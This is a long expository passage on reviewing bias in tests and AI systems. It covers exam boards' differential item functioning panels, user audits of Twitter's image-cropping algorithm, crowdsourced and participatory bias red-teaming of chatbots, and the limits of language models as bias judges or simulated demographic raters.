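After each exam, the board calculates differential item functioning (DIF) and sends every question in category C to a panel, whichever group the question favours. It sets its flagging criteria loosely, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer biased questions. The panel usually has 10 to 15 members, all certified emergency physicians. The board picks them at random from volunteers while ensuring a mix of ethnicities, genders and regions. Two specialists in test statistics, one of whom is also a linguist, run the meeting and begin by explaining the difference between a gap in results and a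 bias.

The panel then decides whether each question is biased and, if so, whether the source of the bias is something that emergency physicians need to know. A question about sickle cell disease may favour some groups, but the panel keeps it because doctors have to recognise the disease. The panel can remove a question that uses one hospital's nickname for a laboratory test, because knowing the nickname has nothing to do with competence.

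If one member believes that a question is biased in this way, the panel recommends deleting or reworking it. The exam's editors make the final decision, but they must give a reason based on the question's medical content to keep it unchanged. In effect, the board uses any-vote to raise concerns, which the editors then settle.

Over eight years the board analysed 3,736 questions and flagged 597. The panels recommended removing 62 of those, and the editors deleted 48. About half of the panels' objections concerned racial bias, and most of the rest concerned regional terms or ways of practising medicine. In the 2020 qualifying exam, the statistics flagged 50 of 75 questions and the panel objected to two.

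The voting rule makes the panel's low objection rate more striking. If 12 panellists voted independently, each would have to object to fewer than one flagged question in a hundred for the panel to object to only 10.4%. The members deliberate together, so their votes are not independent, but the low rate clearly does not come from a majority outvoting a perceptive minority.

Two other test makers report higher rates. *Identifying and Addressing Item Bias in the General Pediatrics Certifying Examination* (Dwyer, Brucia and colleagues, 2023) describes how a diverse panel of 12 reviewed questions from the 2021 exam for American paediatricians, and *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* describes how a fairness committee reviewed a psychological test.

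| Test | Questions flagged for DIF (%) | Flagged questions in which reviewers found a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UK physicians | 0.3 | 0 |
| US emergency physicians | 16.0 | 10.4 |
| US paediatricians | 2.8 | 14.3 |
| Emotional intelligence | 11.2 | 50.0 |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the test makers used different criteria for flagging questions and gave reviewers different information. The British clinicians worked alone without knowing which group had done worse. The emotional intelligence committee, which objected to six of 12 questions, considered the statistical findings along with the content. Knowing the result may help reviewers notice a real fault, but it also makes inventing a plausible explanation for a false alarm easier.

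In all four cases, the reviewers saw only flagged questions. Nobody knows whether the emergency medicine panels would also have objected to 10% of the unflagged questions. If they would have, their objections would not be evidence of what caused the DIF.

### Poor detectors, or detectors of something else

This evidence could mean that panels are bad at finding biased questions. Reviewers who know the subject and the groups concerned have repeatedly failed to pick the questions flagged by statistical analysis, and the British clinicians could not explain such questions even after they had been identified.

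The other reading is that panels and statistics detect different things. A question that implies a group is inferior is unacceptable even if members of the group answer it as well as anyone else and its DIF is therefore zero. Hambleton and Rodgers mention researchers who believe judges can assess whether a question is fair but cannot detect bias in the statistical sense.

Some evidence suggests that trained reviewers can recognise the faults they are looking for. Engelhard et al. (1999), in *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*, gave 39 members of a working review committee 75 questions that the researchers had already classified by type of flaw. Eight types were cultural, such as unfairly favouring one sex, and eight were technical, such as factual errors. The reviewers' accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%, and they did better on cultural flaws than on technical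 ones. But a reviewer who rarely flagged anything could also score well if most of the questions were free of most flaws. The scores also depend on the researchers' view of what counts as a flaw.

The statistics are also an imperfect standard. Zwick found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples. According to *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study by the American test maker ACT, a sizeable share of the flags may be false when only about 5% of questions are flagged.

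Such errors can make even a perfect panel look poor. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions are unfair, and that the statistics flag half of those along with 5% of the others. Only ten of the 59 flags would be correct. A panel that identified exactly the 20 unfair questions would overlap with the statistical flags on only those ten, for a kappa of 0.23. On a test of ordinary length, a researcher might easily report no significant agreement.

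Earlier reviews also affect which faults remain to be found. Plake notes that the questions in a finished exam have often already been screened once. If a panel has removed references to football and the word "hog" before anyone takes the exam, the statistics will mostly flag questions whose faults are hard to see.

Even so, the first interpretation is probably right that reviewers cannot reliably predict, by reading a question, whether people of equal ability from different groups will do equally well on it. Making the panel more diverse did not solve this problem in Schoener's study or in the British one. Panels seem better suited to finding offensive content and judging whether a known difference is relevant.

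Reviewers can also learn from statistics what to look for. ETS found from years of data that questions on military topics tend to be harder for women than for men with the same scores, so its writers now avoid such questions in tests of general skills. They still write questions about wars for American history exams, where the subject requires them.

### What carries over to machine learning

AI developers would probably benefit most from copying the emergency medicine board's division of work. A developer can first use data to find differences between groups, since some biases only show up across many outputs. A varied panel of domain experts can then judge whether each difference has a legitimate cause. For example, if a hiring system rejects more women than men with similar experience because it favours people with a forklift licence, recruiters and warehouse staff can say whether the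 job requires one.

The formula itself is harder to transfer because it needs a measure of ability. An exam with 200 questions provides that measure for every candidate, but a hiring system may make only one decision about each applicant, and the employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done. Matching people on the system's own score reintroduces the circularity that test makers face. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this problem only because they had medical records as well as the algorithm's scores.

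AI developers have an advantage over exam boards because they can submit the same application under another name, as in a correspondence experiment. An exam board has to compare candidates matched on ability, since it cannot have the same candidate resit the exam as a member of another race. Developers still need data on real people, because changing a name would not have revealed that some pupils called a car a hog.

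Open-ended outputs are also difficult because DIF methods work best when each answer is either right or wrong. Plake describes two problems with licensing exams that ask candidates to perform tasks. These exams have fewer tasks than other exams have questions, so researchers have less data for matching candidates. Scorers also have to use their judgement and can often see a candidate's sex or ethnicity, so the scoring can itself be biased. Researchers have extended the Mantel–Haenszel method to tasks with several possible scores, but a person or another model still has to grade an essay-length chatbot answer first.

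Small groups are hard to measure in both fields. The emergency medicine board follows a recommended minimum of 200 people in each group. Many ethnic minorities in a medical specialty have fewer members than that, and the numbers of women or older people within them are smaller still. A developer can generate thousands of outputs about a small group, but still needs enough of its members to take part to measure how well a system works for them.

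A test maker can delete an unfair question, but doing so after people have taken the exam changes what the exam covers and may make the old pass mark wrong. Developers can also delete a faulty question from a benchmark, but that corrects only the measurement. If the model's behaviour is at fault, they have to change the model and test it again.

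## Users and red teams who search for bias

People who use a system in daily life decide for themselves what to try, whereas exam panels and most of the reviewers described so far judge questions that somebody else has chosen. Users can therefore find problems that no developer thought to check for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in a photo-captioning program. The team learned only after the release that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

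### How users audit a system

Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour while using a product and looked into it, which they call everyday algorithm auditing. They divide such an audit into four phases:

- initiation, when one or more users notice something wrong during normal use
- awareness raising, when they tell other people
- hypothesising and testing, when users propose explanations and try them out
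- remediation, when the company changes the system, or when journalists, courts or regulators take up the complaint

An audit can skip phases or stop early. On the travel site Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. They tried other combinations and confirmed that this was the lowest possible score. The site had no forum, so they could only warn each other in their reviews. The case got little publicity, but the company later lowered the minimum to 1.

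Small business owners on the review site Yelp suspected that it hid favourable reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising, and they used a forum to compare their experiences. Their complaint led to wide publicity and several lawsuits, but they never proved it and the lawsuits failed. The attention a user audit receives is therefore a poor guide to whether the users are right.

How much evidence users need depends on the complaint. When a programmer found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas", one example was enough, because the label would be unacceptable however rarely it appeared. Shen and colleagues call this instance-based auditing, as opposed to comparison-based auditing, which is needed when bias shows up only as a pattern across cases.

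### Twitter's cropping algorithm

In 2018 Twitter began using an algorithm to crop photographs in posts to a standard size, according to Lowyat's *Twitter's image cropping algorithm has slight bias against Black people and men*. Developers had trained it on eye-tracking data, which record where people look in a picture. According to Good Morning America, the algorithm scored every region of a new image and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

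In January 2019 a Twitter user complained that the site's preview of a picture of two men and two women had cut off both women's heads and shown their chests. Few people took notice. In September 2020 a PhD student named Colin Madland posted pictures of a video call on Twitter to show that Zoom was failing to recognise a Black colleague's face. The preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two sides of the picture, and the preview still showed only him.

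Thousands of people joined in. One user put Barack Obama at one end of a long picture and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the color of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, might explain the algorithm's choice, so the user swapped the ties and got the same result. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

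These tests were sensible, but many reused the same two faces. They ruled out position and neckties as explanations for McConnell's advantage over Obama, but not smiles or glasses, and they could not show how often the algorithm favored lighter-skinned people in general. Users may also have been more likely to post striking failures than ordinary crops. If 1,000 people each tested a different pair on an unbiased algorithm, it would pick the white person about 500 times, and those 500 results, posted without the others, would look like overwhelming evidence of bias.

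Twitter replied that it had tested the algorithm before launch and found no evidence of racial or gender bias, according to REVOLT's *Twitter reveals image-cropping algorithm was biased toward white people and women* (2021). The company explained in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its engineers had put two faces into one image in random order and checked which one the algorithm preferred. They compared white people with Black, Indian and Asian people, and men with women. Twitter admitted that it should have published the method at the time so others could repeat the test.

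Twitter then analysed its image-cropping algorithm again and announced the results in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). Reuters' *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people, men* (2021) gives the overall figures for sex and race.

| People compared | Group favoured | Difference from equal treatment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 |
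| White and Black women | White women | 7 |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 |

Equal treatment here means that each person in a pair is equally likely to appear in the crop, so a 4% difference presumably means that the algorithm picked the white person in about 54 of every 100 pairs. Someone who tested a single pair would have had a 46% chance of seeing it pick the Black person. A test needs about 625 pairs for a four-point gap to be twice its standard error. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a test of that size could easily miss the bias. This is one possible reason the company found none before launch.

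The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but only Twitter's larger analysis showed its size and that it was much stronger among women than among men. The biggest gap was against men, whereas the 2019 complaint had been that the algorithm cropped out women's heads. Twitter also checked whether the algorithm tended to focus on women's bodies and found no evidence that it did. Its researchers suggested causes for the gaps, such as image backgrounds and eye colour, but said that none was an excuse, according to Rappler (2021).

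One blogger, exde601e (2021), quoted Twitter's figures on race and argued that users had exaggerated a marginal issue. A difference of four points from parity is hard to notice in one person's posts. But in a million pictures of one white and one Black person, the algorithm would show the white person in 80,000 more pictures than the Black person.

Twitter largely abandoned the algorithm, KRDO reported in *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it's ditching it*. The company began showing pictures of standard shapes in full and let users preview a picture before posting it. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on machine learning ethics at Twitter, wrote that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people".

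Later in 2021, Twitter published the cropping code and held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, at the hacker conference DEF CON. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, and Twitter did the same for bias. Entrants found several problems besides the racial one, and Twitter's researchers later acknowledged that a professional audit cannot foresee everything. Shen and colleagues point out that such contests depend on people with technical skills, although the entrants could build on what ordinary users had already noticed. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock welcomed Twitter's openness but said that companies also need internal teams working on bias.

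### How participants divide the work

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied 17,984 tweets about the cropping algorithm, ImageNet Roulette, Portrait AI and the Apple Card. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that labelled people's photographs to expose offensive categories in a well-known image collection. Portrait AI redraws selfies as old European paintings, and users complained that it made people of colour look white. Goldman Sachs, which issues the Apple Card, was accused of giving women lower credit limits than men.

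The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand according to what each contributed, then trained a program to sort the rest. The program was about 88% accurate.

Share of tweets in each case, in per cent:

| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Supplied evidence | 9.7 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 3.7 |
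| Spread news or information | 4.7 | 30.6 | 17.6 | 85.1 |
| Added social or technical context | 8.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| Reacted emotionally | 69.2 | 13.3 | 8.1 | 0.3 |

In the cropping case, 10,160 people took part, but only 6% posted more than once. About 1,100 tweets supplied evidence and 640 proposed an explanation or a test, while most of the others expressed surprise or anger. Li and colleagues argue that these reactions still mattered because they helped attract journalists and pressure the company. The high share of evidence for Portrait AI is partly misleading because many people posted their portraits without meaning to test anything.

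The term "everyday users" is also slightly inaccurate for the people who contributed most. Of the ten who tweeted most about cropping, seven had a research or technical background. Eight of the ten whose tweets spread furthest had more than 1,000 followers.

Well-known people can win attention for a claim before anyone has checked it. In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a prominent programmer, tweeted that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar experience. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation two days after Hansson's first tweet, and about a year and a half later it concluded that there had been no unlawful discrimination against women. One critic objected that the regulator's methods fell short of modern auditing standards, so the dispute continued. The tweets could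 not have settled it either, because only about 90 of them supplied evidence, mostly personal accounts from people whose finances nobody else could compare.

### The Bias-a-Thon

Organisers can also invite the public to search for bias. In autumn 2023 Penn State University held a Bias-a-Thon for its students, staff and faculty, with prizes of $250 to $1,000 for the best four entries. Each entry had to include the prompt given to an AI tool, a screenshot of the response and an explanation of why it was biased. The contest drew 52 people and 75 valid entries, most of them about ChatGPT.

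A screenshot records only one response, which may have been a fluke. Guo, Venkit and colleagues tested for this in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*. After setting aside nine unsuitable entries, they ran the other 66 repeatedly on nine language models from 2023 and 2024, and counted 53 of them (80%) as reproducible.

The true share of reproducible entries is probably lower than 80%, because the standard for reproducing a bias was lenient. When an entry asked for a story or other text, a single biased response from any of the nine models was enough. When an entry offered a choice, it counted if any model picked the same option more than about 70% of the time, whichever option that was. For example, one entry asked who was late in the sentence "The doctor yelled at the nurse because he was late." The original model had answered "the doctor", and the entrant objected to the assumption that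 doctors are men. A model that always answered "the nurse" would also have counted as reproducing this bias, although that is the opposite answer and arguably the more natural reading.

The same measure makes it hard to compare models, because a model that answered at random or always chose the first option would score close to zero, just as an unbiased model would. Llama 3.1 scored 0.28 and the older Llama 2 scored 0.01. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that newer models can be more biased, but Llama 2's low score may not mean that it is less biased.

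The reproducible entries covered gender, race and religion, age, disability, language, history, culture and politics. Many concerned jobs, crime and hiring, areas where researchers had been reporting bias for years. Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* reports that one of the winners asked an image generator for computer scientists receiving an award and got almost only younger white men.

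The top entry found less predictable biases. Models rated a person with clear skin as more trustworthy than one with acne, and a person with high cheekbones as more employable than one with low cheekbones. The contest's organiser, Amulya Yadav, said that earlier research may have overlooked many such examples. Other entrants found that models assigned speakers of a local dialect to one-bedroom homes and speakers of the standard language to four-bedroom ones, and that models described Harvard graduates more flatteringly than graduates of other good universities.

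These discoveries are a good argument for letting people choose what to look for. They do not support the stronger claim in the title of Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*. Guo and colleagues compared their entrants' methods with methods that experts had described elsewhere, but did not have experts and laypeople test the same models under the same conditions.

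### Korean graduates who tested for prejudice against themselves

In South Korea, people use the derogatory word *jibangdae* for universities outside the Seoul area. Employers may rate their graduates lower for the same work, and the stigma extends to friendships and marriage. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities and gave each 45 minutes to draw out this prejudice from a chatbot, usually ChatGPT.

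Participants used their own experience to decide where to look. A private tutor had heard that parents in one area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so they tested how the chatbot would portray such a parent. Others kept probing when a response gave them the same unease they had felt in real encounters.

Besides insults, they objected to responses that assumed regional universities were inferior, which was the problem they recorded most often (35 times). In another 27 instances, the chatbot presented discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some responses advised people to overcome the disadvantage through their own efforts, which an outsider might take for sensible encouragement.

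Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. They were trying to provoke prejudice, so their success rate does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter it, or whether experience made the participants better at finding it. One participant said that someone who has not faced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions", but no graduates of Seoul universities, the out-group, attempted the same task for comparison. STAR made such a comparison and found no significant advantage for in-group attackers.

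Participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The effect sizes below are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
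| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some participants came to think that the chatbot's responses reflected what other Koreans privately believed. The study had no control group, so Kim and colleagues cannot say how much of the distress came from seeing prejudice against the participants' own group, and how much from reading hateful material or doing a demanding task. They also did not check whether the effects lasted.

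Even so, 14 participants said that 45 minutes was too short. Many said they were proud of their work, felt they were protecting other people, and would trust chatbots less readily in future. Kim and colleagues describe this as a change from passive users to "guardians". The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence of distress, because it comes from interviews and the researchers had introduced the task as a way to make AI safer.

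### Objections to relying on volunteers

Volunteers are rarely typical of the people a system affects. Every Bias-a-Thon entrant belonged to the same university and had a degree or was studying for one, as Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?*, an earlier version of the article on the event. Some systems are also closed to the people they affect most. Li and colleagues mention the tools authorities use to assign housing or predict risks to children, which families cannot test and may not know about.

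Volunteers also tend to look for harms they have already heard of. Organisers can spread the effort by assigning topics, as the STAR researchers did. But organisers can assign only the topics they think of, and few would think of acne. A sensible compromise is to assign most of the work and leave some time for free exploration.

A large number of reports doesn't show that a problem is common, since many people may be repeating one popular example. People can also duplicate each other's tests unknowingly, which could easily have happened with the cropping tweets because they were spread across 883 separate conversations. Shen and colleagues suggest asking some participants to collect and summarise what the rest have found. The organisation can then treat each reported problem as a hypothesis and test it on a sample chosen in advance, as Twitter eventually did. Such a test can also show that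 a reported problem doesn't exist. It requires staff with access to the system and permission to act on the result, which companies do not always provide.

The most serious objection is that searching for prejudice hurts the people who already suffer from it. Kim and colleagues screened out seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma, watched participants for distress, and offered a rest and a debriefing afterwards. They paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, and participants who stopped early kept the full amount. Distress still rose sharply, and because everyone received the same protection, the study's design leaves unclear which measures helped. Screening may also exclude people who have experienced the worst discrimination and know most about it.

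It is fair to pay people for this work, but Shen and colleagues warn that rewards can weaken the motivation of those who would have looked for problems anyway. What organisers reward also matters. In the Korean study, a participant succeeded only when the chatbot insulted people like them, and several felt relieved when it refused. Kim and colleagues propose also counting good responses as achievements. This might make the work less painful and would give developers examples to learn from. Participants had complained that the chatbots expressed prejudice in many ways but kept repeating the same few objections to it.

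## AI models as reviewers of bias

Searching for bias is slow and sometimes distressing for people, so developers increasingly give the work to language models. A model can rate thousands of outputs overnight. But it could replace a panel of people from different backgrounds only if its ratings reflected the same range of views.

### Two ways to use a model

The more common method is the model judge, which scores outputs against a rubric, as GPT-4.1 does in HealthBench. Developers might ask it to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly a story reinforces a harmful stereotype. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of 49 healthcare studies using model judges had them score answers one at a time. Other studies had the judge pick the better of two answers.

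An AI model used as a judge tends to give much the same score each time, so running it ten times doesn't produce ten different opinions. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, people's ratings varied about seven times as much as GPT-4o's, relative to the average rating.

In the second method, developers try to supply those opinions with personas. They tell the model to answer as, say, a Black woman or a man in his sixties, and repeat the question for as many groups as they like. They may also ask the model to estimate what share of a group would object to an output.

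### Whose judgements a model reproduces

Models that aren't given a persona agree with people fairly well on average. For *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 models and 247 people in the UK rated the harm of 1,580 associations, such as one between Jewish characters and jobs in finance. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the people's.

Models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. Models from American, European and Chinese companies shared this pattern, so switching to another company's model would not remove it. The gaps were at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. About 90% of the human raters were White, so another panel might disagree with the models about different stereotypes.

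*Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) compared how 130 disabled Americans, 45 disabled Indians and eight AI models rated social media comments from 0 to 10 for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. The English set contained 85 ableist comments and 15 others.

Average ableism rating:

| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in India | 6.97 | 2.43 |
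| Disabled people in the US | 6.47 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (US) | 9.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o (US) | 8.98 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | 8.32 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (US) | 7.61 | 0.70 |
| Nanda (India) | 7.04 | 2.29 |
| Gajendra (India) | 6.98 | 3.91 |
| Krutrim (India) | 6.37 | 0.13 |
| Airavata (India) | 4.01 | 1.18 |

Phutane and Vashistha conclude that the American models overrate harm. But three of the four also rated the other comments lower than either group of people did. Those three used more of the scale and distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of comment, so they were not simply quicker to see ableism.

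The ratings of individual comments show more clearly whose ratings the models' scores resembled. One commenter told a disabled person that attending a charity for their disability had been very motivating. Disabled Indians mostly found the comment encouraging and rated it 2.8, while disabled Americans found it patronising and rated it 5.78. The American models rated it 6.18. Mentioning India in the instructions significantly changed the scores of only one model, Nanda. Language had a larger effect. The American models' toxicity rating for "What is wrong with you?" fell from 8.32 in English to 3.17 in Hindi, although Indian participants' ratings were generally similar in both languages.

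Model judges can also understate a gap in healthcare. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) reports that both models and people rated GPT's medical answers about African women as less empathetic, but people's ratings showed a larger difference.

### Models told to answer as members of a group

Giving an AI judge a group's persona could correct its default view if the model answered as members of that group would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The study included 3,200 people and four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. For 16 identities, it compared the models' free-text answers with those of group members and those of outsiders imitating the group.

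Wang and colleagues found two faults. The first is misportrayal, in which a model's persona resembles an outsider's imitation of a group more than it resembles the group itself. For example, when GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. The researchers also asked what life was like for each group and compared the answers on six measures for each of the four models. The persona was significantly closer to the imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of these 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. A likely cause is that outsiders write much of the online text that names these groups.

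The second fault is that models flatten groups, making their members seem more alike than they are. On nearly every measure, a hundred answers from a model varied less than a hundred answers from real members of the group, probably because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text. Raising the model's randomness setting did not make its answers as varied as people's, and at the highest setting GPT-4 produced nonsense. Giving the model a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often made its answers more like those of Black participants, but differences remained.

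Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in rating tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, which are the closest to bias review. A larger study with newer models did find a problem there. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families against 43,402 ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness by 971 people. They compared the full spread of ratings on a five-point scale, using the similarity score

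*s* = 1 − ¼ Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that the model gives one of the first *k* answers, *Q*ₖ is the share of the group that does so, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to 4. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. If half of a group answers 2 and half answers 4, a model that always answers 3 has the right average but scores only 0.75.

Without a persona, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. Personas made the match worse for several other groups in models that had been through post-training, as chatbots have. For offensiveness ratings, the match score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women. With personas, the models exaggerated how much these groups' ratings differ from the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but a Black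 persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Personas improved the match for every group in versions of the same models without post-training, which suggests that post-training causes the problem.

Other evidence is more favourable. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, found that personas improved agreement with people about toxicity in four of five smaller models. Mistral-7B's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the persona specified LGBTQ status and political affiliation. But the researchers selected the best of 255 possible combinations of eight traits, so part of the gain may be luck. Specifying all eight traits was never best. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*,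 found that text difficulty and individual annotators' sensitivity explain more of the variation in agreement between models and people than demographics do.

### Estimating a group's average opinion

Simulation may work better for the narrower purpose of estimating a group's overall view. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group would find each of 120 comments toxic, then checked the estimates against the answers of at least 50 group members per comment. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five women.

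This standard is easier to meet than it may seem. Suppose 30% of women would call a comment toxic. If one woman's yes-or-no answer is used to estimate that share, the average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Averaging four women's answers reduces the error to about 0.05, but a model that was always wrong by 23 percentage points would do as well. The comparison is still relevant in practice because many datasets have only three to five ratings per item.

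The models' errors grew as groups became more specific and were generally larger for less common groups. People were also better than most models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's views of a comment would differ. The method is therefore least reliable for the groups that are hardest to recruit. It also gives a percentage without the reasons, so it would not have revealed that STAR's in-group annotators objected to indirect references.

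### Whether several models make a panel

Developers could instead combine different models. Two studies from 2026 examined how much models differ in their review comments on scientific papers. Neither concerned social bias, so they provide only indirect evidence about bias review.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

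| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Correct, highly significant and well supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3 | 48.2 |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 50.2 |

Of the points the models raised, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and about 82% of those were correct. The models were good at laborious checks, such as reading the code submitted with a paper. They often failed to account for what specialists in a field regard as normal, and sometimes reported information as missing when the paper contained it.

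The models also repeated each other. When the researchers paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, 20.9% of the pairs from two models made the same point, compared with 3.4% of the pairs from two people. This sixfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because human reviews were longer and so produced more pairs. Model reviews averaged 4.2 points and human reviews averaged 8.8, so the rates correspond to between three and four matches for two models and between two and three for two people. Even so, two models probably shared most of their points, while a second person repeated only about a quarter of the first person's.

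*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in 75,800 reviews written for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Detection software classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Across different papers, the reviews classified as AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. That difference is small, but the researchers found a larger one when they had models review 60 of the papers. Similarity across papers was 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for the conference's reviewers. The measure reflects wording as well as substance, so some of the similarity is stock phrasing. But the models' scores also correlated more with each other (0.49) than with people's scores (0.15).

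These findings suggest adding one model to a human panel for bias review rather than replacing the panel with several models. In the study of *Nature* papers, a model repeated a person's points hardly more often than another person did, so a model added to a panel would probably find some problems the people had missed. A second and third model would add less because models tend to miss the same problems, which also weakens a human panel when its members do so.

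How much models' errors overlap depends on the task. According to *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), averaging three different models' toxicity ratings brought them 35% closer to people's. If the models' errors had been fully independent, with no shared bias, the improvement would have been about 42%, so the models made fairly different mistakes. But in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, two AI judges' ratings correlated more with each other (0.40) than with people's (0.13).

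### Where AI review is strongest

Pattern-level bias suits models well, because finding it requires reading far more text than a panel can manage. For StereoTales, Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion, and left the rest open. Three models then read each story and recorded the character's other traits. For a fixed trait *a* and another trait *b*, the researchers calculated

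lift = P(*b* given *a*) / P(*b*)

The researchers kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, meaning that one trait appeared at least twice as often as usual when the prompt specified another. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters to finance. The models that recorded the traits could introduce errors of their own, such as assuming a character's sex from their job, but manual checks in English and French found few invented traits.

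Models can also run correspondence experiments continuously. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes an automated test that submits a medical question five times, changes the patient's demographics or the question's style or tone, and submits it five more times. It records a possible bias whenever the majority answer changes. The test doesn't require deciding which answer is right, although somebody still has to judge whether the change is medically justified.

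An AI judge can also apply the same threshold to every output, so developers can compare this month's system with last month's. But its scores can be consistent and still wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

### Judges that share the model's blind spots

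An AI judge may have learned from the same text as the model it reviews and so miss that model's errors. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that ordinary agreement scores cannot show whether a judge is accurate or has the same gaps in knowledge as the model. Of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed, 36 used judges from the GPT family, 13 involved no human experts, and only one tested the judge for demographic bias.

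StereoTales provides some direct evidence of shared blind spots. Education, employment and income were among the traits that appeared most often in the models' harmful associations, and among those whose harm the models underrated most. A developer who relied on such a model to judge bias would get the least warning about some of the most common stereotypes.

Judges also tend to favour text they wrote. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that later research traced this partly to how familiar the text is, so a judge from another company may have the same preference if both models learned from similar material.

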